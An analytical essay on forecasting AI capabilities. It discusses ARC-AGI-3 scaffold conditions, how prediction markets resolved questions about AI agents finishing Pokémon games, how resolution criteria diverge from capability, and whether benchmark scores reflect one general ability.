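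OpenAI reran Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the settings only helped Sol retain its earlier reasoning and gave it no information about the games.

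François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but thought the differences acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

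ARC Prize now tests models under two conditions and labels each result accordingly. The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. Neither gives the model tools by default, so it can't run code or search the web. The published score comes from a single run. The rules cap the cost of a run at $10,000, although the published costs for GPT-6 Astra range from about $17,000 to $50,000.

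ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best standard score at maximum effort. With the standard scaffold, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort. That difference could be chance, since each figure is a single run, or a little reasoning may be worse than none when the scaffold then discards it.

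The most recent scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Fable's second figure, which is its top score in ARC Prize's *Results*. That list doesn't separate the two conditions, but the score is so far above Fable's standard one that it presumably comes from the adapter.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
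| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads under one condition and Astra under the other. With the adapter, the benchmark is saturated and barely distinguishes these models, while their standard scores span 31 points.

Mixing scores from the standard scaffold and the adapter produces a false trend. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard scaffold, Astra's gain over Sol was 55 points. The adapter accounted for the other 37 points of the reported 92-point gap.

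But a scaffold's contribution depends on the model inside it, so a forecaster can't subtract 37 points from other adapter scores. The adapter added 80 points to Astra's score at low effort, and OpenAI's similar settings added 25 to Sol's on the public games. The safest trend uses one scaffold throughout. On the standard scaffold, the record still rose from 7.8% in July to 81.2% in November.

Even that series may not measure the same thing throughout, because a company that can't build help into the scaffold can build some of it into the model through training. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, came out after the benchmark's format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, and it did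 worse in one game with an unfamiliar combination of rules.

### Scaffolds built for the benchmark

Custom scaffolds reached high scores on ARC-AGI-3 much earlier. On 1 July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a score of 78.4% for OPINE-World. In this scaffold, one agent writes a program that simulates the game, tests it and keeps correcting it, while another plays the game and plans its moves in the simulation. The developers reported the score themselves, on public games that anyone could study in advance.

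Researchers' advance knowledge of a task can greatly affect an agent's score. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a scaffold by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score reflects the researchers' understanding of that game more than Claude's.

Custom scaffolds can still work on new games. ARC Prize also ran a competition in which entrants built their own systems and faced games they had not seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) says the team's entry at the halfway stage had a small open model write and run Python, treating each game as a programming problem. The design relies on many assumptions about the kind of game it will face, but none about any particular game.

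### Testing the model or the whole system

Those who favour a minimal scaffold want to know what the model can do by itself. If a developer has supplied the map, the route and the approach to the puzzles, a win doesn't show whether the model could have managed without them. Chollet argues that a truly general system shouldn't need people to prepare it for each task, since ordinary people can play these games without preparation. Driving tests and law school entrance exams likewise allow very little help, even though lawyers spend their careers working with colleagues.

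Others reply that nobody will use the model alone. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so a test that deletes it doesn't measure the product customers use. One follower of the Pokémon runs compared testing a model without a good scaffold to testing a person with parts of the brain inactive. On this view, the relevant measure is what people can get done with the best available system, including any help they would give it in practice.

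The second group is right that no scaffold is neutral. Deleting the reasoning had large effects on the score, even though it looked like a way to treat all models equally. But this doesn't justify every kind of help, since remembering its own reasoning helps a model in almost any task, while a boulder-puzzle helper is useful only in a few rooms of a few games. Chollet's rule draws the line between general features and preparation for the test, which is roughly the right place.

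The model's contribution is harder to separate from the scaffold's when the model builds its own tools. In a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which allowed it to run code, Astra wrote a program for finding its way through a maze game, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. Gemini also wrote its own route finders. A model that writes a pathfinder during the run is demonstrating another ability, rather than having one replaced by the developer's code. ARC Prize nevertheless treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of model and tools, partly because its human testers had no way to run code.

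A minimal, fixed scaffold suits questions about how fast models are improving, which of two models is more capable, or how an agent will handle a task nobody has prepared for. Forecasters can extrapolate results from such a scaffold without also predicting what developers will build around the model. However, the resulting forecasts will be too late for tasks people badly want done, because people will build whatever extra support the agent needs to do them.

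Testing the whole system suits questions about when an AI system will first do something, or what customers will be able to use it for. To answer these questions, the forecaster also has to estimate how much effort people will put into building the system. According to Faisal, more than 8,000 teams entered the two ARC Prize competitions of 2026, but few business tasks will attract that many engineers. For a task with a small market, products people already use are a better guide than the best custom scaffold.

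Success with heavy help has tended to come before success with little. Gemini won Pokémon with a scaffold like Claude's about ten months after its first win. On the older puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) reported in December 2025 that a custom scaffold around Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54%, when the best model without one scored 37.6%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard record passed OPINE-World's figure after four months, though on a different set of games. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and all come from games and puzzles with large followings, but they suggest that when a heavily assisted agent reaches a milestone, a barely assisted one may follow within a year.

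## How resolution criteria come apart from the capability

In early 2025, a user called Sketchy wrote rules for Manifold's question *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025) to define how much help an agent could have and still count as finishing a Pokémon game. The rules were careful, but the answer still depended on a helper program that nobody had anticipated.

### The "Pokèmon Master" market

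To count, a model had to finish one of the main Pokémon games, winning every badge and beating the final opponents. It was allowed unlimited attempts, and its developer could give it knowledge files and special instructions. Sketchy ruled out training the model on Pokémon or on video games in general. The developer could improve the scaffold during a run, but could not help with the specific problem the model was stuck on. Afterwards, the system had to be able to finish the whole game without further changes.

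Sketchy also allowed only "minimal" help from ordinary programs, as opposed to language models. The standard for comparison was the pathfinder in Claude's scaffold, which Sketchy thought was already "a little bit cheating". Help that was roughly twice as bad might not count.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* on 2 May. Bradshaw told the other traders that this shouldn't count because Zhang had changed the scaffold too much during the run. Among other things, Zhang had added a second copy of Gemini with its own instructions for solving the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Sketchy agreed that this was "significantly over the boundary".

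Zhang then started a new game with the same scaffold, including the boulder helper, and said he would step in only if a limitation of the system left Gemini stuck. A trader called jack objected that the helper's instructions spelled out how to reason about the puzzles: look at the gates and switches, work out which puzzles remain, then find the pushes that solve them. Sketchy called the helper the worst part of the setup but accepted it because the rules didn't forbid instructions written for the game, the helper had been there from the start, and a language model was still making the decisions. For that last reason, the limit on programs didn't apply to the helper either.

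jack also pointed to the map, which recorded every tile Gemini had seen and calculated which ones it could reach. Claude's tool covered only the current screen. Bradshaw replied that Claude and o3 received the same kind of information in a less refined form, and that Sketchy had written the market with such scaffolds in mind. On 4 June Sketchy ruled that the new run would count if Gemini finished it, though it was "on the edge". Manifold lists the market as resolved yes on 10 June 2025. No Claude model finished the game until eleven months later.

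Both rulings fit the written rules. The first run depended on help that Zhang devised during it, while the second tested whether the completed system could finish the game without further help. But the boulder helper did the same work in both runs, and Zhang could include it from the start of the second because he had already watched Gemini get stuck. A developer can easily satisfy a ban on mid-run help by restarting with the help already included. The yes ruling is good evidence that Gemini could finish the game inside Zhang's scaffold, but it doesn't show whether Gemini could have solved the boulder puzzles on its own.

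Sketchy remarked that the benchmark was getting "goodhart'ed", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. Sketchy kept the original criteria anyway, which was fair to people who had already traded on them.

### The same game under other rules

Gemini's first run might have failed Manifold's *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer* (2025) for a different reason. Its rules let developers change a model's instructions during a run, so the boulder helper would probably have been acceptable. But they disqualified a run if a person pressed a button or told the model to take a specific action. Because of a bug in the original game, Gemini needed to talk to a certain opponent twice to get a key, and Zhang had told it so. One trader thought this might invalidate the run. Another participant called it a very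 fine line, since a person who didn't know about the bug might never have got past it either.

Manifold's market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* allowed developers to use any scaffold and tools, provided nobody helped after setup. Gemini's win in May did not settle the market, apparently because Gemini had played *Blue* and the question named *Red*. The market resolved yes on 12 June, after o3 finished *Red*.

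One trader had predicted a contest over who could write the best scaffold. Another imagined an extreme scaffold, a program that reads the game's random seed from memory and looks up a winning list of button presses for it. By the trader's count, it would need only 256 lists. A language model that did nothing except start this program would arguably have met the rules.

Questions about a single public stream have the opposite problem. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened in March 2025 and was due to close at the end of the year. Results from Gemini, o3 or GPT-5 could not resolve it. Forecasters also had to guess when Anthropic would release new models, how Hershey would change the scaffold and whether he would keep the stream going.

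*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* argues that Hershey's stream is the best test of underlying progress because similar projects give their models much more help. A question about that one stream is still a reasonable way to track what Claude can do with little help. But anyone who used it to track when language models in general could finish a Pokémon game would have been a year late.

Questions about a single streamed run also depend on the stream's recordings. Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025) offered many separate answers about one run by Claude Opus 4. The stream went down for several days, during which Claude passed through a tunnel and two towns. The market's creator resolved answers to yes if the events must have happened for Claude to be where it was, and used the developer's logs for some of the rest. According to the logs,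 Claude was in Lavender Town at message 52,279, which settled a bet on whether it would arrive before step 55,000. The creator had also warned traders that any answer that was annoying to check would be cancelled.

### Yes without the ability, no despite it

In September 2026 a system called Jev finished *Pokémon Red*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026), Jev picks from a list of options, given some facts about each. It is not a language model and cannot read the screen. Claude Opus 5 watched the game's log and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, and the developer, Andrew Boyd, also used tips from viewers. The scaffold's change log had 474 entries, most describing a failure and its fix. Another developer, Christian Mathiesen, let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the first town.

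Jev's win would count as a yes on a question that asked only whether "an AI" would finish *Red*, even though much of the problem-solving went into the list of options. Sketchy's rules would have excluded the win because Jev isn't a language model and because it received specific help during the game.

A no resolution can be just as misleading. Under the rules of the market on Claude's fourth run, every remaining answer resolved to no if the game was reset, even if the stream continued. The game was reset in August 2025. A trader noted that one of Claude's creatures, a Spearow, had not yet evolved into its stronger form. Claude had evolved a different creature earlier in the run, so it could probably have evolved the Spearow with more time.

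Rules about who can win a prize can have the same effect. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* concerned a prize for the first fully open-source system to score 85% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in a contest that capped computing costs at about $0.42 a task. Reported scores were still well below 85% at the deadline, so the open-source rule made no difference. It would have mattered six months later, because Claude Fable 5 had passed 85% by then but was ineligible as a closed model.

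### Changing scaffolds and human judges

A benchmark's owner may change the scaffold while a forecasting question about the benchmark is open. Suppose someone had asked in March 2026 whether any model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% with the provider adapter but not in the standard scaffold, so the answer would depend on which setup counts, a distinction that didn't exist when the question opened. ARC Prize still expects a future general AI to solve the games in the standard scaffold.

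Small changes can be made during a run that is supposed to have none. Bradshaw reported two during Gemini's later run. The navigator now waited for a moving character to get out of the way, and Zhang had corrected a mistake about which trees blocked the path. Zhang considered one a convenience and the other a bug fix, which seems fair, but treating them as harmless was a judgment call.

Some questions depend nearly entirely on the creator's judgment. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us* said that one could make the case for either yes or no, and picked yes. The evidence included an agent that changed about 200 lines across nine files to let users delete spam comments. One trader asked whether a feature counts if a person ends up rewriting most of the code. If such features didn't count, the same agents and evidence could well have led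 to a no.

### Metaculus's "weakly general" AI

The best-known question with this kind of trouble is older than any of these models. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a single system would meet four conditions:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize
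- do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses common-sense questions about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

There are two versions of the SAT condition, one of which also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Practically any model trained on the web would fail that requirement, so whether a high score counts can depend on which version applies.

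Metaculus still listed the question as open in October 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters and a median forecast of September 2027. By then several AI systems had earned full marks at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder test than the SAT. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met by February 2026, leaving only the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. The question requires one system to meet all four conditions, so successes by three different models are not enough, though a newer model could presumably match all three.

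The Turing test is also more doubtful than Mollick's count suggests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. It also notes that nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more. Metaculus's administrators have had to work out from old transcripts what an equivalent test would involve. Metaculus opened a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), in September 2021. The question allowed dates up to 2100, but Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous about a month later.

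The *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement doesn't have this problem of interpretation, but somebody must connect a model to the game, stay within the 100 hours and document all 24 rooms. A company gains little from doing this with a forty-year-old game, so the fact that the question is still open is weak evidence that current systems can't do it. Some traders have bet on this gap between capability and resolution. In Manifold's market on artificial general intelligence, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader said they bought "no" shares because of the Atari game and the single-system requirement.

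Resolution criteria can also diverge from capability when the task is ordinary work. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made that January. She judged the result of one, about organising a child's birthday party, unclear because agents might manage it if someone put more effort and money into the scaffold than anybody would want to for a child's party. Another was about writing a publishable mathematics paper. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She called that milestone ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

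### What a price says about the capability

A yes usually requires three things. The capability has to arrive before the deadline, somebody has to make a qualifying run and finish it, and the judge has to accept the run. If C is the arrival of the capability,

P(yes) = P(C) × r × a,

where r is the probability of a finished, qualifying run once the capability exists, and a is the probability that the judge accepts such a run. With P(C) = 0.9, r = 0.7 and a = 0.9, the result is 0.567, or 57%. A trader who is 90% sure that models will be able to do the task should still sell "yes" shares at 70%.

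Dividing a price by r × a gives the probability of the capability. The table shows this calculation for a price of 57%.

| Chance of a qualifying run (r) | Chance of acceptance (a) | Implied chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 106% |

The last row is impossible, so a reader who believes in those values of r and a has to conclude that the traders disagree, or that they expect a yes to be possible without the capability. In the second case the formula needs another term:

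P(yes) = P(C) × r × a + (1 − P(C)) × f,

where f is the probability of a yes if the capability does not arrive. With f = 0.2, the first example barely changes, from 57% to 59%. But if the capability has only a 30% chance of arriving, the price should be about 33%, which is higher than the chance of the capability itself. Loose criteria inflate the price most when the capability is unlikely.

The value of r also depends on how close to the deadline a model is released. Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 325 hours to finish *Red*, which is 13.5 days of uninterrupted play. An equally fast model released in the last week of December can't finish the game in time for the question to resolve yes by the end of the year.

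By the time of Sketchy's June ruling, the "Pokèmon Master" market was priced at 85%, up from 79% after a single purchase of 1,000 units of play money. Gemini had already finished the game once with nearly the same scaffold, so there was little doubt that it could. Most of the remaining 15% must have been doubt about whether a run would finish and whether Sketchy would accept it.

Some questions never get an answer. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025) asked whether people could place such orders through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. About 1,300 forecasters gave it a 75% chance, and Metaculus annulled it 20 days after it opened. The published probability for such a question applies only if the question is not annulled.

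### Better questions and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to name one version of the scaffold and accept only results from that version. This makes comparisons between models much cleaner, but it works only if outsiders can inspect the code. Bradshaw pointed out that the full scaffolds for Claude, Gemini and o3 were all private. A fixed version also becomes outdated, as the original ARC-AGI-3 scaffold did once models came to rely on reasoning that it deleted.

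A question writer can instead limit the help an agent gets. Sketchy's "twice as bad" was hard to apply because no one can measure how bad a pathfinder is. A list is easier to check: screenshots only, one file of notes, no map or route finder, and no instructions about particular puzzles. The ban on puzzle instructions would by itself have disqualified Gemini's second run. Any list will have gaps, because developers invent forms of help that its author didn't foresee. Strict limits also exclude systems that people would actually use, as the ARC prize's open-source rule did.

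Requiring several successful runs protects against a lucky win. For *Red* this would be expensive, because three runs at the speed of Opus 4.7 would take 975 hours, or about 41 days of continuous play. If nobody pays for the second and third runs, the question resolves no by default. Repetition is more practical with shorter games. Epoch AI has models play part of the card game *Earthborne Rangers* 10 or 30 times, and each playthrough of that part takes a person two to four hours. Repeated play also makes it possible to measure whether models improve with practice. Epoch AI tells the models to aim for the highest score on the final fifth of the playthroughs, and it saw very little sign of improvement.

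Testing a model on an unseen game prevents it from relying on memorised guides or a scaffold built around one game. *Oh no, OpenAI hasn't been meaningfully advancing the frontier* describes a market, priced at 30%, in which the AI may train on a wide range of video games but must then transfer what it has learned to an unseen game. The question writer must find a game that is new to the model, keep it out of the next model's training data and establish how hard it is for people. qingze's trial with a fan-made Pokémon game showed that a slower run may just mean the new game has a harder first maze.

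A question can fall back on judgement in case nobody runs the test it calls for. In Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, if no adequate test takes place, the market resolves to the creator's own probability that an existing AI could win after four months of work by one engineer. The creator promised not to trade. The fallback keeps the question about the capability, but traders are then partly forecasting one person's opinion, and one of them complained that the market was pretty much a coin flip. Metaculus's question about fully general AI spreads the responsibility more widely. A copy on Manifold accepts a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Developers have an interest in making such a statement, so the resolution may depend heavily on how "credible" is judged.

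Making a question conditional on a test being run keeps it from resolving "no" just because nobody ran the test, but forecasters' effort may be wasted. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) applied only if someone carried out such a test by April 2023. It attracted 162 forecasters and was annulled.

None of these remedies removes a bias that Cotra noticed in her own milestones. She chose them partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI systems. Well-written questions may therefore resolve yes before AI systems have the vaguer abilities people care about, even if every question is judged correctly.

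The best remedy is to ask several linked questions, because no single set of rules then has to serve every purpose. Suppose traders give a 90% chance that some model will finish a game by a given date with any scaffold, and a 60% chance that one will do so with only screenshots and notes. Every success of the second kind also counts as the first, so the prices imply a 30% chance that some model will finish by then, but either every success will have needed more help or nobody will have documented a run with less. A third question can be about the criteria themselves. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves only after some system satisfies Metaculus's definition, when the question's creator judges whether that system is strong AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the definition is too weak.

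Only seven people had traded on that market, so the figure is weak evidence, and each extra question leaves fewer forecasters for the others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests using AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and anyone can ask them as many questions as they like, including conditional ones such as "if a model finishes the game, will it have had a map?" About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

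## When success on one task indicates general ability

People who agree that an agent has finished a task can still disagree about what else it can do. Psychologists face a similar problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They ask about a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its designers say it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language model benchmarks, whose designers often skip the question. According to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, that review of 445 benchmarks found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

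For a task that stands in for general ability, construct validity comes down to four tests:

- Does the task require the ability?
- Do scores on the task rise and fall with scores on other tasks that require it?
- Does success predict later performance on different tasks?
- Can an agent succeed by a shortcut, without the ability?

How much a success should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how likely models with and without the broad ability are to finish the task. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a new model has the ability, and a model with it would finish the task 80% of the time. If a model without it would still finish 40% of the time, a success raises the estimate only to 46%. If a model without it would finish 5% of the time, the estimate rises to 87%. Hofstadter mistakenly thought that a program without broad ability had almost no chance of succeeding at chess.

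### The argument from long tasks

People who treat success on a long task as a sign of general progress usually argue that long tasks require planning, memory and the ability to correct mistakes, and that these skills are useful for almost every other task. They conclude that an agent that completes one long task has made progress on almost all the others. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it presented Claude's performance in *Pokémon Red* as a sign that the model could stay focused on open-ended goals.

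There is good evidence that longer tasks can place extra demands on an agent. If every step has to succeed, the chance of success falls with each added step unless the agent notices and repairs its errors. Karten and colleagues saw weaker models fail to do this in Pokémon battles, where they compounded small tactical mistakes and lost battles they could still have won. The researchers call this "panic behavior" and point out that it doesn't show up in coding and maths benchmarks, where one answer has no effect on the next question.

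However, a task can also be long because it is repetitive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that, no matter how many steps a task takes, it should be called long only if the outcome depends on keeping track of what has happened, respecting links between steps, or recovering from errors. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), yet the decisions are simple. In another run, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

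Repeated failure also adds length, and can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. The 112,000 steps that Claude Opus 4.5 spent in the Cinnabar Mansion mostly reflect how long it was stuck. METR avoids this problem by measuring length in human time, and it avoids repetition by including only tasks that are hard to divide. *Red* wasn't designed to avoid repetition, and some of its 26 hours are spent on walking and routine battles.

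An agent can also succeed through persistence rather than skill. Suppose a task contains ten puzzles, each with 30 possible moves, only one of them right. If each puzzle stays solved, an agent that tries every move needs at most 300 attempts. If the agent must get all ten right in a row and learns only whether the whole sequence worked, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences, too many to try. *Red* is mostly like the first case. Claude Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. A software task is also like the first case if the agent can run tests that show which part of the program is still broken, and METR says very few of its tasks penalise mistakes.

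For some kinds of work, task length has little effect on whether AI succeeds. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), people with relevant job experience graded AI output on tasks from the labour market, and success rates fell only slightly as the tasks got longer. If that holds widely, an agent that completes a long task of this kind has shown little more ability than one that completes a short one.

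Planning, memory and error correction may also be less general than claimed. The coding scaffolds that keep a model on track through long programming sessions failed to do so in *Pokémon Emerald*. This was partly due to flaws in the scaffolds, but memory that worked in one setting evidently did not automatically work in another. Some of what looks like planning is also knowledge of the particular task. Claude, for example, knew what came next in the plot from memorised walkthroughs.

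Completing a long task shows that each skill it needs has reached some minimum level, or that luck or the scaffold made up the difference. This is more than most short tests can show, but it doesn't show how much those skills have improved, even if they are general. When the agent finishes depends on whichever skill reaches its minimum last, which seems to have been vision for Claude in *Red*.

### How far scores move together

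If many tasks depend on one general ability, models that do well on one task should do well on the others. Psychologists noticed this pattern in people's test results more than a century ago and attributed it to a general factor. They developed factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that would account for the correlations among the scores.

Language models that rank high on one benchmark also tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so rankings on a coding test match those on a maths test nearly as closely as those on another coding test.

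Estimates of how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single factor explains differ. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the scores behind its capability index. Zhu analysed one public leaderboard, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, then analysed small groups of models that all had scores on the same benchmarks.

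| Analysis | Scores used | Variation explained by one factor | What a second factor separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, with missing scores estimated | About 50% | Claude models from OpenAI's |
| Zhu | 96 model settings on 12 benchmarks | 79% | No second factor passed the statistical test |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 models on 4 to 13 benchmarks | 78% to 90% | Coding and long documents from web search and contest maths |

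The highest figures need some caution because only six models had taken all 13 benchmarks in the widest group that Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so one or two factors will explain much of the variation almost automatically. Their stronger evidence is that, given a new model's scores on five benchmarks and data on older models, their method predicted its other scores with a median error of 4.83 points across 27 models. General ability, plus one adjustment for the kind of task, evidently accounts for most of what public benchmarks measure.

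Benchmark scores correlate partly because models improve over time. Two unrelated skills will correlate if both improve every year, as shoe size and vocabulary do among children. Epoch AI warns that this inflates some correlations, including those involving METR's time horizons, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zhu found that the general factor closely tracked release dates. Removing the date trend from every benchmark cut the factor's share of their common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 model settings, that drop is very uncertain (the interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33), but a large general factor remained. The lower figure is more relevant for choosing between two models released in the same month, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because removing the trend also removes real progress.

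The differences between models that the general factor doesn't explain depend partly on the developer. In Epoch AI's data, the models that scored highest on the second factor were all Claudes, and the lowest-scoring models included GPT-5 and GPT-4o. High scores went with strength in computer use and office tasks, and low scores with strength in vision and very hard maths. The second factor was only borderline significant, but it is consistent with Anthropic's known priorities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a second factor that concerns the type of task, and they cite research linking it to how much training a model has had on tasks of that type.

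Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something separate from academic tests. The four work benchmarks did not form their own factor. A prediction based on three factors explained 81% of the variation in their scores, compared with 77% for a simple average of the other benchmarks. But the gain was about as large for the academic benchmarks, and it disappeared with a different family of statistical methods. A software benchmark can therefore rank models much as other benchmarks do and still contain a little extra information.

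### Pokémon and the standard benchmarks

Karten and colleagues checked whether Pokémon fits this pattern. They took an earlier version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, which covered 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and added battling scores for the 16 models they had tested themselves. The battling score is a model's estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Two factors explained 91% of the variation in the standard benchmarks but only 27% in battling. The rank correlation between battling and its closest benchmark was 0.77, and the average strength of the correlation across all benchmarks was 0.45. They conclude that battling measures abilities "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to existing tests.

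"Loosely related" would be a fairer description. The average ignores whether each correlation is positive or negative, so with 16 models, chance alone would produce an average strength of about 0.2 even if battling had nothing to do with the benchmarks. The observed average is more than twice that. Sixteen models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely, so an observed 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.77. The highest observed correlation, which is also 0.77, is high partly by luck because it was the highest of 49, so it doesn't establish a close relationship.

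The analysis also covers only battles. A battle lasts 20 to 100 turns against an opponent who hides part of their team, and the scaffold describes the situation to the model in text. Finishing *Red* mostly requires navigation, and the computer-controlled opponents are much weaker. We therefore can't infer from this study how finishing the game correlates with anything else.

*Orak* (2025), a video game benchmark, reports scores for the early part of *Red*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9, while six small open models all scored zero. Those results are in the expected order, but o3-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason, also scored zero. On the capability index of Ho and colleagues, o3-mini at its high setting scores 2.29, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 and far above GPT-4o at 1.77. Poor image recognition can't explain the zero, because the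 models received the game as text in these runs. A model can evidently do well on the usual tests and fail completely at a game that weaker models can play.

Other games fit the general pattern better. Balrog, a collection of games in Epoch AI's data, has a weight of 0.27 on the general factor, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Long software tasks also fit well. The index of Ho and colleagues accounts for most of the variation in METR's horizons, although some of that fit, too, comes from both measures rising over time.

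### Whether success predicts performance elsewhere

Correlation among existing models doesn't show that success on one task comes before success on others. METR's horizon grew from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, while no Claude model finished *Red*. One developer's models are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that finishing the game is an early sign of skill at long software tasks.

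Even two software benchmarks may not predict each other. When Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons from SWE-bench Verified scores alone, their predictions for held-out models were worse than guessing the average. They had few models, so the poor result probably reflects noise as well as a real difference between the benchmarks. Combining many benchmarks worked much better, which is a good reason to distrust any single one.

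Time horizons in different fields allow a broader check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates them from nine existing benchmarks, with almost no new testing. These benchmarks had published AI scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take people, and METR fitted the same kind of curve it uses for software. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the slope it had found in its own tasks, so those horizons are rough.

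In mid-2025, horizons for software, contest maths and science questions ranged from about 50 to over 200 minutes and were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser grew at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter. The self-driving horizon, which METR calculated from data on Tesla's cars, doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

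Agreement in growth rate and agreement in level have different uses. Suppose two fields both double every T months, and the horizon in one is g times shorter. The slower field is then behind by

lag = T × log₂ g.

If the time horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter than for software and both double every 4 months, computer use lags by about 23 months, in line with METR's estimate of around two years. A forecaster could then predict that computer use will reach a given milestone about two years after software does. This works only while the two horizons grow at the same rate. The self-driving horizon doubles every 20 months, so over two years it grows 2.3-fold while the software horizon grows 64-fold, and the lag between them keeps increasing.

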